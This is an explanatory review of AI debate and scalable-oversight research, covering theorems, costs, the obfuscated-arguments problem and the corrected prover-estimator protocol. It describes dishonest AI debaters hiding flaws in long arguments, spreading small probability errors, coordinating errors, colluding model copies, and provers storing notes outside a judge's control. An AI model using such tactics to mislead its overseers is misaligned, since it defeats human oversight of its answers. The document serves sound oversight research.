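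Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 paper covers debates without cross-examination, in which the judge has to read everything the debaters send. A full transcript would be too long, so the debaters search for the error by halves:

1. A states the complete contents of M's memory at the halfway point of the run.
2. B says whether the first or the second half of the run contains the error.
3. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left, and the judge checks that step.

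A debate about a million-step run takes about 20 rounds. The debaters do O(T log T) work, and the judge does O(S log T) work and makes O(1) oracle queries. The procedure resembles the prime-counting debate, except that Bob now has enough computing power to find out which half is wrong. He reruns M on the disputed stretch, which halves every round, so he does about 2T steps in all.

The judge has to read more as S grows, because each message is a full copy of M's memory. If M has to keep a whole contract in memory, each of the 20 messages is at least as long as the contract. The version with cross-examination is therefore much more useful for checking long documents.

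### A contract with 20,000 clauses

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their model with the examples of contracts and laws. Interpreting these takes human judgement, and small errors matter: misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Suppose an AI model drafts a contract of 20,000 clauses and its developers want to know whether to reward the draft.

The instructions M might be to check whether each clause agrees with the client's brief and whether any two clauses conflict, and to answer yes only if every check passes. There are 199,990,000 pairs of clauses, so a full run takes about 200 million judgements, more than any team of lawyers could make for a single training example.

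In the debate, the drafting model writes a verdict for every clause and every pair of clauses, together with the passages it relies on. The reviewing model then names one pair. Clause 812 lets the client cancel at 30 days' notice, and clause 14,377 voids any cancellation in the first year. A lawyer reads these two clauses and decides whether they conflict. The draft earns a reward if they don't and none if they do.

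The lawyer reads two clauses however long the contract is. The models do much more work, and it grows quickly because a contract ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs of clauses. Their developers could reduce this work by instructing M to compare only clauses that share a defined term. M would then miss some conflicts, but the theorem would still hold because it guarantees only that the debate returns M's answer. The developers still have to choose instructions that lead to a useful answer.

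Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep both models running after training, but without human judges. Users would trust the drafter's contract as long as the reviewer raised no objection. In the 2018 proposal, the trained model could answer alone.

### When raters disagree

The protocols described so far assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. People don't always do so, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the model to a stochastic oracle, which answers yes with some probability. This makes the transcript random too, and A has to state how likely each entry is.

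This gives a dishonest debater a new way to cheat, by misstating every probability by an amount too small to detect and letting the errors add up. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 approvals and raters would give every one with certainty. If A claims that each approval has a 99.9% chance, each claim is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but the implied chance of getting all 1,000 is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, instead of 100%.

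The theorem therefore needs a limit on how sensitive M is to such errors. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle 𝒪 if, for every other oracle 𝒪′ and every question x,

|P(M says yes with 𝒪) − P(M says yes with 𝒪′)| < K × (largest difference between 𝒪 and 𝒪′ on any single question).

K can be as large as the number of steps. It is about 1,000 for the plan that needs all 1,000 approvals, but only about 1 for a procedure that reports one of 1,000 judgements picked at random.

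The stochastic protocol goes through the transcript entry by entry:

1. A states a probability that the next entry is 1.
2. The two sides draw the entry together. Each contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the numbers and drop the whole part. The entry is 1 if the result is no larger than A's probability. The result is uniformly random as long as one side chose its number at random, so the other side can't steer it.
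3. B may stop the debate if it thinks A's probability is wrong.
4. If B stops it, the judge puts the disputed question to many raters and compares their answers with A's figure. A loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, where d is 150K rounded up. If B never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Model A leaves one out and says that a person would find such a flaw in it with probability ¾. If B objects, the question goes to raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to ¾. The honest side has to know how people would vote, but not whether the study is really flawed.

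When M is K-Lipschitz, the debaters run in O(K²T log T) time, and the judge runs in O(K² + l log T) time and makes O(K²) oracle queries. Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so the right side may win only 60% of the time. Taking the majority result of about 65 debates would raise that to about 95%.

The theorem matters because the number of human judgements depends on K and not on T. The protocol saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a run of a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000.

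The constants are also very large. The judge draws 192 × d² × ln 100 samples at the disputed step. With K = 1, d is 150, so the judge needs about 20 million ratings. A sharper proof could lower this number a good deal, but not to a handful, because the judge has to notice a gap of 1/600 between A's probability and the real one. Even 90,000 ratings would measure a fifty-fifty question only to within a standard error of that size. The theorem shows that human effort need not grow with the length of the task, but it doesn't give a procedure that anyone could run today.

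Rewriting M can sometimes lower K. Suppose that 95% of raters would give each of the 1,000 approvals. If M takes the majority vote of a few hundred raters at each step, the result hardly changes until the approval rate falls to near 50%, and K drops to about 3 by a rough calculation. The debaters do the extra work of simulating the additional ratings. This doesn't help at steps where raters split almost evenly, because a small shift in opinion still reverses the majority.

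### Proposed solutions and a machine-checked proof

Often nobody can write the instructions in advance, and the model has to propose a solution as well as check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this case by adding a first step, in which debater A writes down a proposal and an argument for it. Complexity theorists call the two together a witness. The two sides then debate whether the program that checks witnesses would accept this one.

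In the caffeine example, the researcher would ask whether caffeine improves learning and tell the model to devise a plan, justify it and carry it out. The plan and its justification are the witness. The checking program consists of going through the steps of the justification, confirming that each one is clearly correct, and then following the plan. The judge again checks only one disputed step.

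The bounds are essentially unchanged. With a deterministic oracle they are O(T) for the debaters, O(l log T) for the judge and O(1) for the oracle. With a stochastic oracle they match the figures above, including the 3/5 and 2/5. They exclude the work of finding the witness, which the honest debater is given. The theorem protects against bad proposals but doesn't help a model find good ones, so a model that has the right answer can't win without finding a checkable argument for it.

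Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote out the stochastic theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They did this mainly to learn Lean, and the formal version differs in some details, such as taking its random draws from an outside source instead of the debaters. The constants also differ, and they tell readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones. Lean's check can't show that the assumptions fit real models and raters, but it does rule out mistakes in the reasoning from assumptions to conclusion, which are a real risk in this field, as the error in the prover-estimator theorem showed.

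### The price of the guarantee

The main drawback is that the whole argument must exist in a form that a person with unlimited patience could check step by step and agree with, even though nobody reads all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation. A contract review can meet it, but a model that recognises a strong move in Go without being able to explain why does not. The debate about primes below 2^100 doesn't meet it either, because the full count is far too long to write down.

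Debaters with unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 framework, can handle such cases. If the honest debater has only ordinary computing power, a dishonest one can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take exponential time to find. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether there is a model between these two.

People must also be able to judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Model judges had similar trouble with the logic puzzles in DeepMind's 2024 experiments.

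Finally, the honest debater has to predict human judgement very accurately. It wins by writing down what raters would say, so a debater that understands a question better than the raters can lose by giving the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether an approximate prediction is enough, and whether the guarantees still hold if the oracle is wrong on some questions, but they prove neither.

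In the contract example, suppose lawyers misjudge one comparison in 10,000, always by seeing a conflict that isn't there. They would then make about 20,000 mistakes in 200 million comparisons. A dishonest reviewer needs to find only one of these mistakes to get a sound contract rejected, and it chooses where the lawyer looks. This doesn't count as a failure under the theorem, because M, following the oracle, would have rejected the contract too. Instructions to ask several lawyers about each pair and take the majority answer would remove many of these errors, provided the lawyers don't all make the same mistake.

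### How few bits the judge has to read

A second line of work measures how much the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, across the debate and the input, that a judge must read to decide correctly against any dishonest debater. The debate can be any length.

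They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of the gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which takes three more. For a circuit with a billion gates, log₂(s) is just under 30, so the judge reads 33 bits. All but three of them say where to look.

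In a different protocol, the two sides walk from the circuit's output back to a single input bit, choosing one wire at each gate. The judge then reads one more bit than the circuit has layers, or 1,001 bits for a thousand layers. This is better for shallow circuits and much worse for deep ones.

The main theorem applies the same trick to the judge. Take any debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide. Once the debate is over, Alice also writes out every step of the judge's own reasoning, Bob points to a mistake in it, and a new judge checks that one place. The new judge needs only O(log n) bits for an input of n bits. The theorem is an exact characterisation,

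PSPACE/poly = {functions with debate query complexity O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can settle according to the 2018 theorem, extended by a helper text that depends only on the length of the input. So debate can settle every problem in PSPACE even when the judge reads very little.

The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, or at least log₂(n) − 3 if it may choose at random where to look and be wrong up to a third of the time. Proving a slightly higher lower bound would be a breakthrough. A proof that some efficiently solvable problem needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best bound proved so far for such problems is about 5n.

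In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge needs very few queries, but the number depends on the problem. It is log₂ of the size of the original judge's circuit, plus three, so if that circuit has a trillion gates, the new judge reads 43 bits. They state that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is, but 20 is log₂ of a million, which is only the lower bound.

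The functions in this model are ordinary mathematical functions and no people are asked questions, so 33 bits also does not mean 33 human judgements or a few seconds of a person's time. The researchers list human judgement among the open problems. They give the debaters unlimited computing power, which the 2023 paper had worked to avoid. They also ask whether debates between real language models scale in a similar way, which nobody has tested.

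### One prover instead of two

Every protocol so far needs one debater to play the honest part. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that this may be unrealistic, because debate requires two equally able models with a proper incentive to debate, one of which is truthful. This slightly overstates the requirement, since the honest debater doesn't have to be honest by character. It needs an incentive to win and the ability to find the fault in the other side's argument. The worry is still reasonable, because two copies of a model might cooperate instead, and a debater that misses the fault doesn't help the judge.

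Chen and colleagues, all at MIT, replace the two debaters with a single model, the prover, that the judge doesn't trust. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the final answer depends on every one of many unpredictable judgements, the judge has to check them all, because there is no opponent to point out a false one.

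The MIT researchers get around this by restricting the computation or the oracle. In the first case, the computation is ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same even if somebody changes a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. Their most efficient protocol for this case works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
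3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the record behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed output.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that the judge misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%, and repeating the procedure lowers it further. For ε = 1%, the judge needs 200 human judgements per run, however long the computation is. The guarantee holds only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Two other protocols for the robust case avoid that assumption but require more work from the judge.

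Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require robustness when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistaken answer could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust.

That works only for some tasks. Suppose a company wants to know whether most of 10,000 complaints describe a safety fault, and 60% of them do. A liar would have to change about 1,000 of the answers to reverse the result, so ε is about 10%, and 20 random checks (2/ε) are enough for one run. But a single conflict among the contract's 200 million comparisons makes it faulty, so ε is less than one in 200 million, and 2/ε is more than 400 million checks, twice as many as it would take to check every pair. Asking several people about each pair increases the number further, because the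 liar only has to falsify half of the answers on one pair.

Redundancy helps the stochastic debate because the condition in that debate limits the effect of small errors spread over all the answers. Robustness, however, has to hold against a liar who puts all the errors where they do the most damage. The legal contract is also the opening example in *How to Avoid Debate*, but a second debater seems hard to replace for this task as long as a single bad clause spoils the contract.

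In their other case, Chen and colleagues put no condition on the computation but require the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so the judge needs to ask only one question, at a random point. A standard method can turn a database into such an oracle. Human judgement doesn't obviously have this algebraic structure, and the judge's questions would be points in a mathematical space, which a person couldn't answer. The researchers present this as a first step towards oracles that a simple model could learn.

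Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work needed in the robust case by rewinding the model. Whoever runs a model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to it. Rewinding replaces the fingerprint and needs no cryptography, so the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The judge makes O(1/ε) queries, and after a one-time setup its running time doesn't depend on the size of the computation, apart from logarithmic factors. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, which repetition can lower. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't rewind, such as a file on another machine.

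They also tested the protocol, using a digit classifier like the judge of the 2018 experiment as the oracle. The computations made between 256 and about 67 million calls to the oracle. The judge needed a median of about 76 calls to reduce the chance of being fooled to about one in a trillion. It became faster than running the computation directly at about seven million calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time.

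The low number of calls depends on the computations chosen. If the judge's calls are simple random spot-checks, 76 of them bring the chance of error down to one in a trillion only when a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong. If 1% were enough, the same confidence would take about 2,800 calls. The experiment tested the mechanics on convenient examples, and no language model acted as the prover.

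| Protocol | Untrusted models | Questions to the oracle | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a written transcript | two, one playing honestly | one | the oracle always answers the same way |
| Stochastic debate | two, one playing honestly | O(K²) | M is K-Lipschitz |
| Chen and colleagues, robust case | one | O(1/ε) | M is ε-robust; the prover can't break the cryptography |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomial case | one | one | the oracle is a low-degree polynomial; the prover can't break the cryptography |
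| Guan and colleagues | one | O(1/ε) | M is ε-robust; the judge can rewind the prover |

Zhang and colleagues keep the single prover but drop the assumption that the judge makes every check correctly. In their model, a person questions a language model about a claim, accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Their example is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for clashes by picking requirements at random. If one of 500 requirements is violated, a random check finds it with probability 1/500, and it takes about 1,500 checks to be 95% sure of finding it. Going through the whole list once would take only 500 checks.

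More checks also give the person more chances to make a mistake. If an organiser wrongly sees a clash in 2% of checks, a sound schedule passes 50 checks only 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues work out which numbers of checks keep both kinds of error acceptably low, given how reliable the person is, and for some tasks no number works. A debate judge makes only one check and so has only one chance to make a mistake, but an opponent with an interest in the outcome chooses that check.

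## Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

The doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues need an argument short enough for the honest debater to work through in full. When the argument is longer, the debaters can explore only a few of its branches. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

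### Recursive debate

The prime-counting debate is a recursive debate. One debater splits a question into smaller ones and answers each, the opponent disputes one answer, and they repeat this until the judge can settle what is left.

If each question splits into ten smaller ones and the debate goes six levels deep, the full argument contains a million claims at the lowest level, and the judge checks one of them. If only one of the million is false, the judge sees it only when the opponent picks the right branch at all six levels, which an opponent choosing at random would do in one debate out of a million.

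Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics puzzles about icebergs, a ball on a string and the like. The researchers kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found new ways to cheat. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections. Some used ambiguous wording and chose a meaning later, so the researchers added the cross-examination rule. Debaters could also stall by returning to the same question, so the researchers deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice of branch. They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

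### A number said to have no factors

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves it is not prime, but no known method can find the factors in a practical amount of time.

Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and offers two supporting claims:

1. No prime below X divides RSA-2048.
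2. No prime from X upwards divides it, apart from RSA-2048 itself.

Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. Whichever one he disputes, she splits its range of numbers again. If Bob could always tell which part contained a factor, he would find the factor after about a thousand rounds and could break a widely used form of encryption. So he has to guess. The debate almost certainly ends on a range with no factor in it, where the judge finds that Alice's last claim is true, so she wins even though both debaters know her answer is false.

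The judge can't fix this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument. If Alice gave a correct proof that the quick test works, he could reply that one of its steps must be wrong but that he can't tell which. In both debates the judge sees a long argument in which every step checked so far holds up, and an opponent who says the error lies elsewhere. A judge who distrusts all such arguments avoids this trick but also rejects many true answers.

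Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof, so failing to find one shows very little. The physics debates worried them more because the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. They also described a way to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

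Honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two of them already contained about 30 claims each when the researchers had worked out less than half of the argument. At the ends of the branches, the two sides often disagreed only slightly, at most about 100% versus 96% probability. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

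They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. In complexity theory terms, the judge can then trust only answers to problems in MA, the class for which a judge who may use random numbers can check a written proof. Theorists believe that MA is no larger than NP, the class a judge can settle with one model and no opponent. If that is right, a second debater does not, in theory, let the judge settle any more problems.

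### The prover and the estimator

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts and decides where the debate goes next. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true.

Before the first round, Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random with that probability and pays Alice a small bonus if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

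1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true, so his estimates together give the chance of every combination of true and false.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, and a fixed rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
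5. Alice receives a reward and picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round.

If p is the probability Bob gave for the current claim, Alice's reward is

weight × bet × (verdict − p),

where the bet is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". When the debate reaches a claim that is small enough, the judge decides it, and the judge's answer replaces the verdict in the formula. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the details the judge needs, so she can't tailor them to the branch. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total.

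Each of Bob's estimates is thus checked against his own next set of estimates, and the judge only has to check the last one.

### How far an error in the parts can move the verdict

The protocol rewards an honest Alice only if her argument doesn't depend too heavily on any single part. Suppose she claims that a drug works, the rule accepts this if at least seven of ten trials support it, and eight do. A draw from Bob's estimates gives the wrong verdict only if at least two of those eight trials come out wrong. If each comes out wrong with probability at most ε, a draw contains at most 8ε such errors on average, so the probability of two or more is at most 8ε ÷ 2 = 4ε.

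The stability of this argument is 4. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims can make the verdict wrong with probability at most ρε, so a lower number means a more stable argument. If one supporting trial were enough, all eight would have to fail together to change the verdict, and the stability would be 1. If all ten trials had to support the drug and did, a single error would change the verdict, and the stability would be 10.

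Complexity theorists know this number as fractional block sensitivity. Consider every set B of subclaims that would change the verdict if all of them were reversed, and give each set a weight w_B of at least zero. Then

ρ = max Σ w_B, with Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the sets that contain any given subclaim.

The eight trials supporting the drug form four separate pairs, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol that relies on the same measure. The paper also gives 4 for an example of a majority vote, and n for a claim whose n parts must all hold.

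### Why the rewards grow from round to round

Suppose that Alice is right about the drug and that Bob lies by giving her claim a probability of 20% instead of 100%. To be consistent, his estimates must then produce a wrong verdict in 80% of draws. The least suspicious way to do this is to have each of the four pairs of trials fail in a different 20% of draws. Each supporting trial then has a probability of 80%, so each estimate is off by only 20 points. If the argument for each trial also has a stability of 4, he can shrink the error to 5 points in the next round and to 1.25 points in the one after. With equal rewards in every round, Bob would lose almost no reward for the lie by the time the judge checked it.

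The protocol therefore multiplies the reward by ρ in each round. With a stability of 4 and three rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can expect the following:

| Stage | Weight of the reward | Smallest error if Bob has lied consistently so far | Alice's gain if Bob's lie ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1/64 | 80 points | 0.0125 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 20 points | 0.0125 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 5 points | 0.0125 |
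| Judge's decision | 1 | 1.25 points | 0.0125 |

Bob takes the same penalty no matter when he returns to the truth, and if he never does, the judge's answer at the end will show that he lied. Lying helps him only by reducing Alice's opening bonus, which has a weight of 1/256. By lowering her chance of collecting it from 100% to 20%, he gains 0.8 ÷ 256, or about 0.003, which is a quarter of the penalty. His best reply to an honest Alice is therefore to tell the truth. Alice only has to follow the subclaim on which his estimate is furthest off, which she can do if she knows the correct answers.

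### One hidden flaw among ten subclaims

Now suppose that Alice lies. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the main claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He then gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true, with the estimates linked so that exactly one subclaim comes out false in every draw. The verdict is always "false", which matches his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check.

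She then has to pick a subclaim and bet on the direction of his error. If the judge could settle it at once, nine times out of ten it would turn out to be true, and a bet that 90% was too low would earn her 0.1. One time in ten it would be the false one, and she would lose 0.9. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting that 90% is too high also has an average payoff of zero. Bob has not found the flaw, but he has stated his uncertainty accurately, and Alice can't profit from it because she knows no more than he does.

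In less simple cases, Alice may have hunches, for example that Bob is too sceptical about a certain kind of subclaim. In the proof, Bob can consult Alice's strategy, so he can find these hunches and adjust his estimates. Each correction brings his estimates closer to the truth, and after a limited number of corrections Alice has no profitable bets left. At that point, she can't tell his estimates from the correct answers by any test she can carry out, which theorists call indistinguishability. Bob may still not know which subclaim is false, but he only needs to correct the errors Alice can detect, however hard the subclaims are.

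Nobody could make these corrections exactly as the proof describes, because working out which bets would pay requires knowing the correct answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists and bounds its size, but training would have to find one.

### Theorem 6.1 and the cost to the estimator

The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, turns these two cases into guarantees. Suppose that the debate splits claims d times, into q subclaims each time, and that n is the length of the question. In its corrected form, the theorem has two parts:

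- Completeness: if the argument is ρ-stable and Alice can answer all its subclaims, each on all but a fraction γ of questions, then she has a strategy whose expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2γ of questions. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payoff at or below P ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions on which her answer is correct, and η is a margin that Bob can make as small as he likes by using more computing power.

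An Alice who always answers correctly therefore earns 1/ρ^(d+1), and an Alice who always lies earns about zero.

A second theorem shows that if both conditions hold on nearly all questions and training gets close enough to a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct on all but a fraction 5ε of questions, where ε is a small allowance for error. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first, Bob gives his best reply, and Alice could not have done better by committing to another strategy.

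The gap between honest and dishonest payoffs determines how many debates training needs. If Bob picked branches at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he would find a single flaw once in q^d debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number grows with ρ^d instead. With q = 10, a stability ρ of 4 and a debate three levels deep, ρ^d is 64 and q^d is 1,000. The opening bonus adds another factor of 4 to the exact bound, making it 256. The difference grows with depth, and at six levels ρ^d is 4,096 while q^d is a million.

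Bob pays for this saving with computing power. The size of his strategy is at most proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² ÷ η²,

counting each consultation of Alice as one step. The exponential factor is there because he has to keep track of every combination of true and false subclaims, and there are 2^q of them. For q = 3, the factor q × 2^(3q) is 3 × 512 = 1,536. For q = 10, it is 10 × 2^30, or about 10.7 billion, which is seven million times as much.

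The margin η also has to be much smaller than the payoff it could hide. If η is a twentieth of 1/256, then 1/η² is about 26 million. These are upper bounds, and a trained model might produce good estimates with far less computation. But unless the splits are narrow and the debates are shallow, the theorem doesn't show that Bob needs little more computing power than Alice.

Narrow splits can still be stable. If Alice supports each claim with three true subclaims and the rule takes the majority, the claim fails only if two of them fail together, so the stability is 1.5. But she then has to find three separate reasons for each claim at every level.

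### Chains of steps that must all hold

Many arguments are chains in which every step must be correct for the conclusion to follow. Proving a theorem and checking a contract for conflicting clauses are examples. A chain of ten steps has a stability of 10, so at depth three the protocol needs on the order of 10³ = 1,000 debates, as many as it would need if it picked branches at random.

This is because Bob can divide his error among many steps. If he gives a true ten-step claim a probability of 20%, he only has to underestimate each step by 8 points. The error per step falls to 0.8 points at the next level and 0.08 at the one after that, so the judge ends up judging a claim that Bob puts at 99.92%. In the drug example, the judge would have seen an estimate of 98.75%. An honest Alice can still show that Bob is wrong about the chain, but the evidence comes in such small amounts that it would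 barely affect training.

This limits how far the protocol solves the obfuscated arguments problem described in 2020. The protocol does stop a dishonest Alice from profiting by claiming that RSA-2048 is prime, because Bob can assign a tiny doubt to each range of numbers. But an honest Alice who offers a long proof that the quick test works must defend a chain of steps, and she may earn almost nothing for it. Beth Barnes made this objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She admired the technical work but did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original report. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, since a judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated can't be misled by one.

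Jacob Pfau, another commenter, thought that most people who knew of the problem had not seen it that way and should learn a lot from the new result. The two views are compatible. Unlike earlier recursive protocols, this one removes the incentive to lie without requiring Bob to find the flaw, but it leaves open how many true answers have stable arguments.

### What the 2026 correction changed

The theorem in the first preprint, of June 2025, was stronger and contained an error. The revision of July 2026 replaced the stability condition and, with it, the main guarantee:

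| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of size ε in the estimates may change the verdict's probability by | less than ε/2 | at most ρε |
| Errors that count | those in each estimate, given how the earlier subclaims turned out | those in the overall probability of each subclaim |
| Growth of the rewards per round | 8/ε | ρ |
| Honest prover's payoff | about 1/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Estimator's cost factor | q × 2^(2q) | q × 2^(3q) |

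Under the original condition, errors shrank by at least half on their way up the argument. The old definition of stability allowed this because it covered only errors that stay small at every step, whatever happened in earlier steps. But a dishonest Bob can coordinate his errors so that a whole group of subclaims fails together with probability ε. This puts each estimate off by only ε overall and makes the verdict wrong with probability ε. Once the definition counts such errors, no argument can have a stability below 1, so none can meet the original condition of one half. The change of definition suggests that the original proof went wrong by leaving out coordinated errors.

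The correction weakens the guarantee considerably. In 2025, the researchers could promise that an honest prover would earn about 1/n even when the full argument had far more than n steps. Now the payoff depends on how stable the particular argument is. However, the corrected theorem also covers chains. Barnes had pointed out that the 2025 condition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, and the theorem now includes these arguments, but with a lower payoff. She had also suggested that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence of who is lying, which the payoff 1/ρ^(d+1) roughly measures.

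### Conditions on the prover and the evidence

Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she makes. The paper calls this condition provability, and it rules out cases in which a model knows an answer but not the steps that would justify it to a person. Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translated texts. Its translation may be right, but it may have no compact argument that a judge could follow. Irving explained in the same discussion that the condition can't simply be dropped, because although mathematicians can rewrite a claim in an algebraic form with plenty of independent evidence for it, a prover may be unable to evaluate any of it.

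The debaters must also be about equally able. A reader of the post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same methods available, as two copies of one model would. He thought Alice could not hide much from a similar Bob who could read her reasoning or her context. If she is a different or stronger model, he expects she could steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against. In the ten-subclaim example, an Alice who had planted the flaw herself could always choose one of the nine true subclaims and collect 0.1 each time.

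Alice may earn nothing for a truthful answer without a stable argument, but she still gains nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. This is less clear if Alice makes her argument stable by adding evidence. The 2025 paper showed that any checkable argument can be made stable if there are enough independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement in it, by replacing the judgement with the majority verdict of the pieces. A judge who accepts that verdict in place of the original question has to know that the pieces are independent.

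The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* shows how shared errors can go unnoticed. Suppose three pieces of evidence are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three rely on the same flawed source and fail together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. Checking any single piece would show a 5% error rate in both cases, so spot checks wouldn't reveal the difference. The 2025 paper had already warned that asking the judges more questions can't establish independence and that somebody has to know how the evidence was produced. In the drug example, this would mean finding out whether several of the trials used the same faulty measurements.

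The theorem's guarantee is an average over many questions. In a particular debate, the judge may not be able to tell who is right, and Alice may sometimes win with a false answer. But her payoff is correlated with the truth strongly enough that answering correctly is her best policy overall. This makes the guarantee better suited to training, where the average reward shapes the model, than to settling one important question. If Alice's average payoff after training stays well below 1/ρ^(d+1), developers can tell that training has not produced a prover who answers correctly with stable arguments.

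### Advice for experiments

The researchers doubt that anyone should train language models with the protocol as written, but they recommend keeping its main features. Most experiments so far have given both debaters the same role. Under the protocol, one model would propose and defend a solution, while the other would look for flaws and judge how plausible the evidence is. This division of roles also suits open-ended tasks, in which someone has to produce a solution before anyone can criticise it.

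They also want the second model to state how uncertain it is. Developers could sample its answer to a subclaim several times and count how often the answer is "true", or read the probability the model assigns to that word. The reward in each round should depend on whether these estimates agree with the model's earlier ones, and the judge should decide only the last claim.

They also advise developers to update the estimator several times for each update of the prover, because the theorem assumes that Bob gives his best reply to Alice's strategy. Otherwise the prover could earn rewards for flaws that a better-trained estimator would have accounted for correctly, and learn to produce more of them.

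Barnes and Irving agreed that earlier experiments were poorly suited to finding the problem. Irving thought that studies since the 2018 paper had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended using well-trained human judges who engage closely with each debate, and requiring them to reach the right answer very reliably. She thought that aiming for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline pushes researchers towards many low-effort, shallow debates. To test how often stable arguments exist, Pfau suggested questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof, so they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

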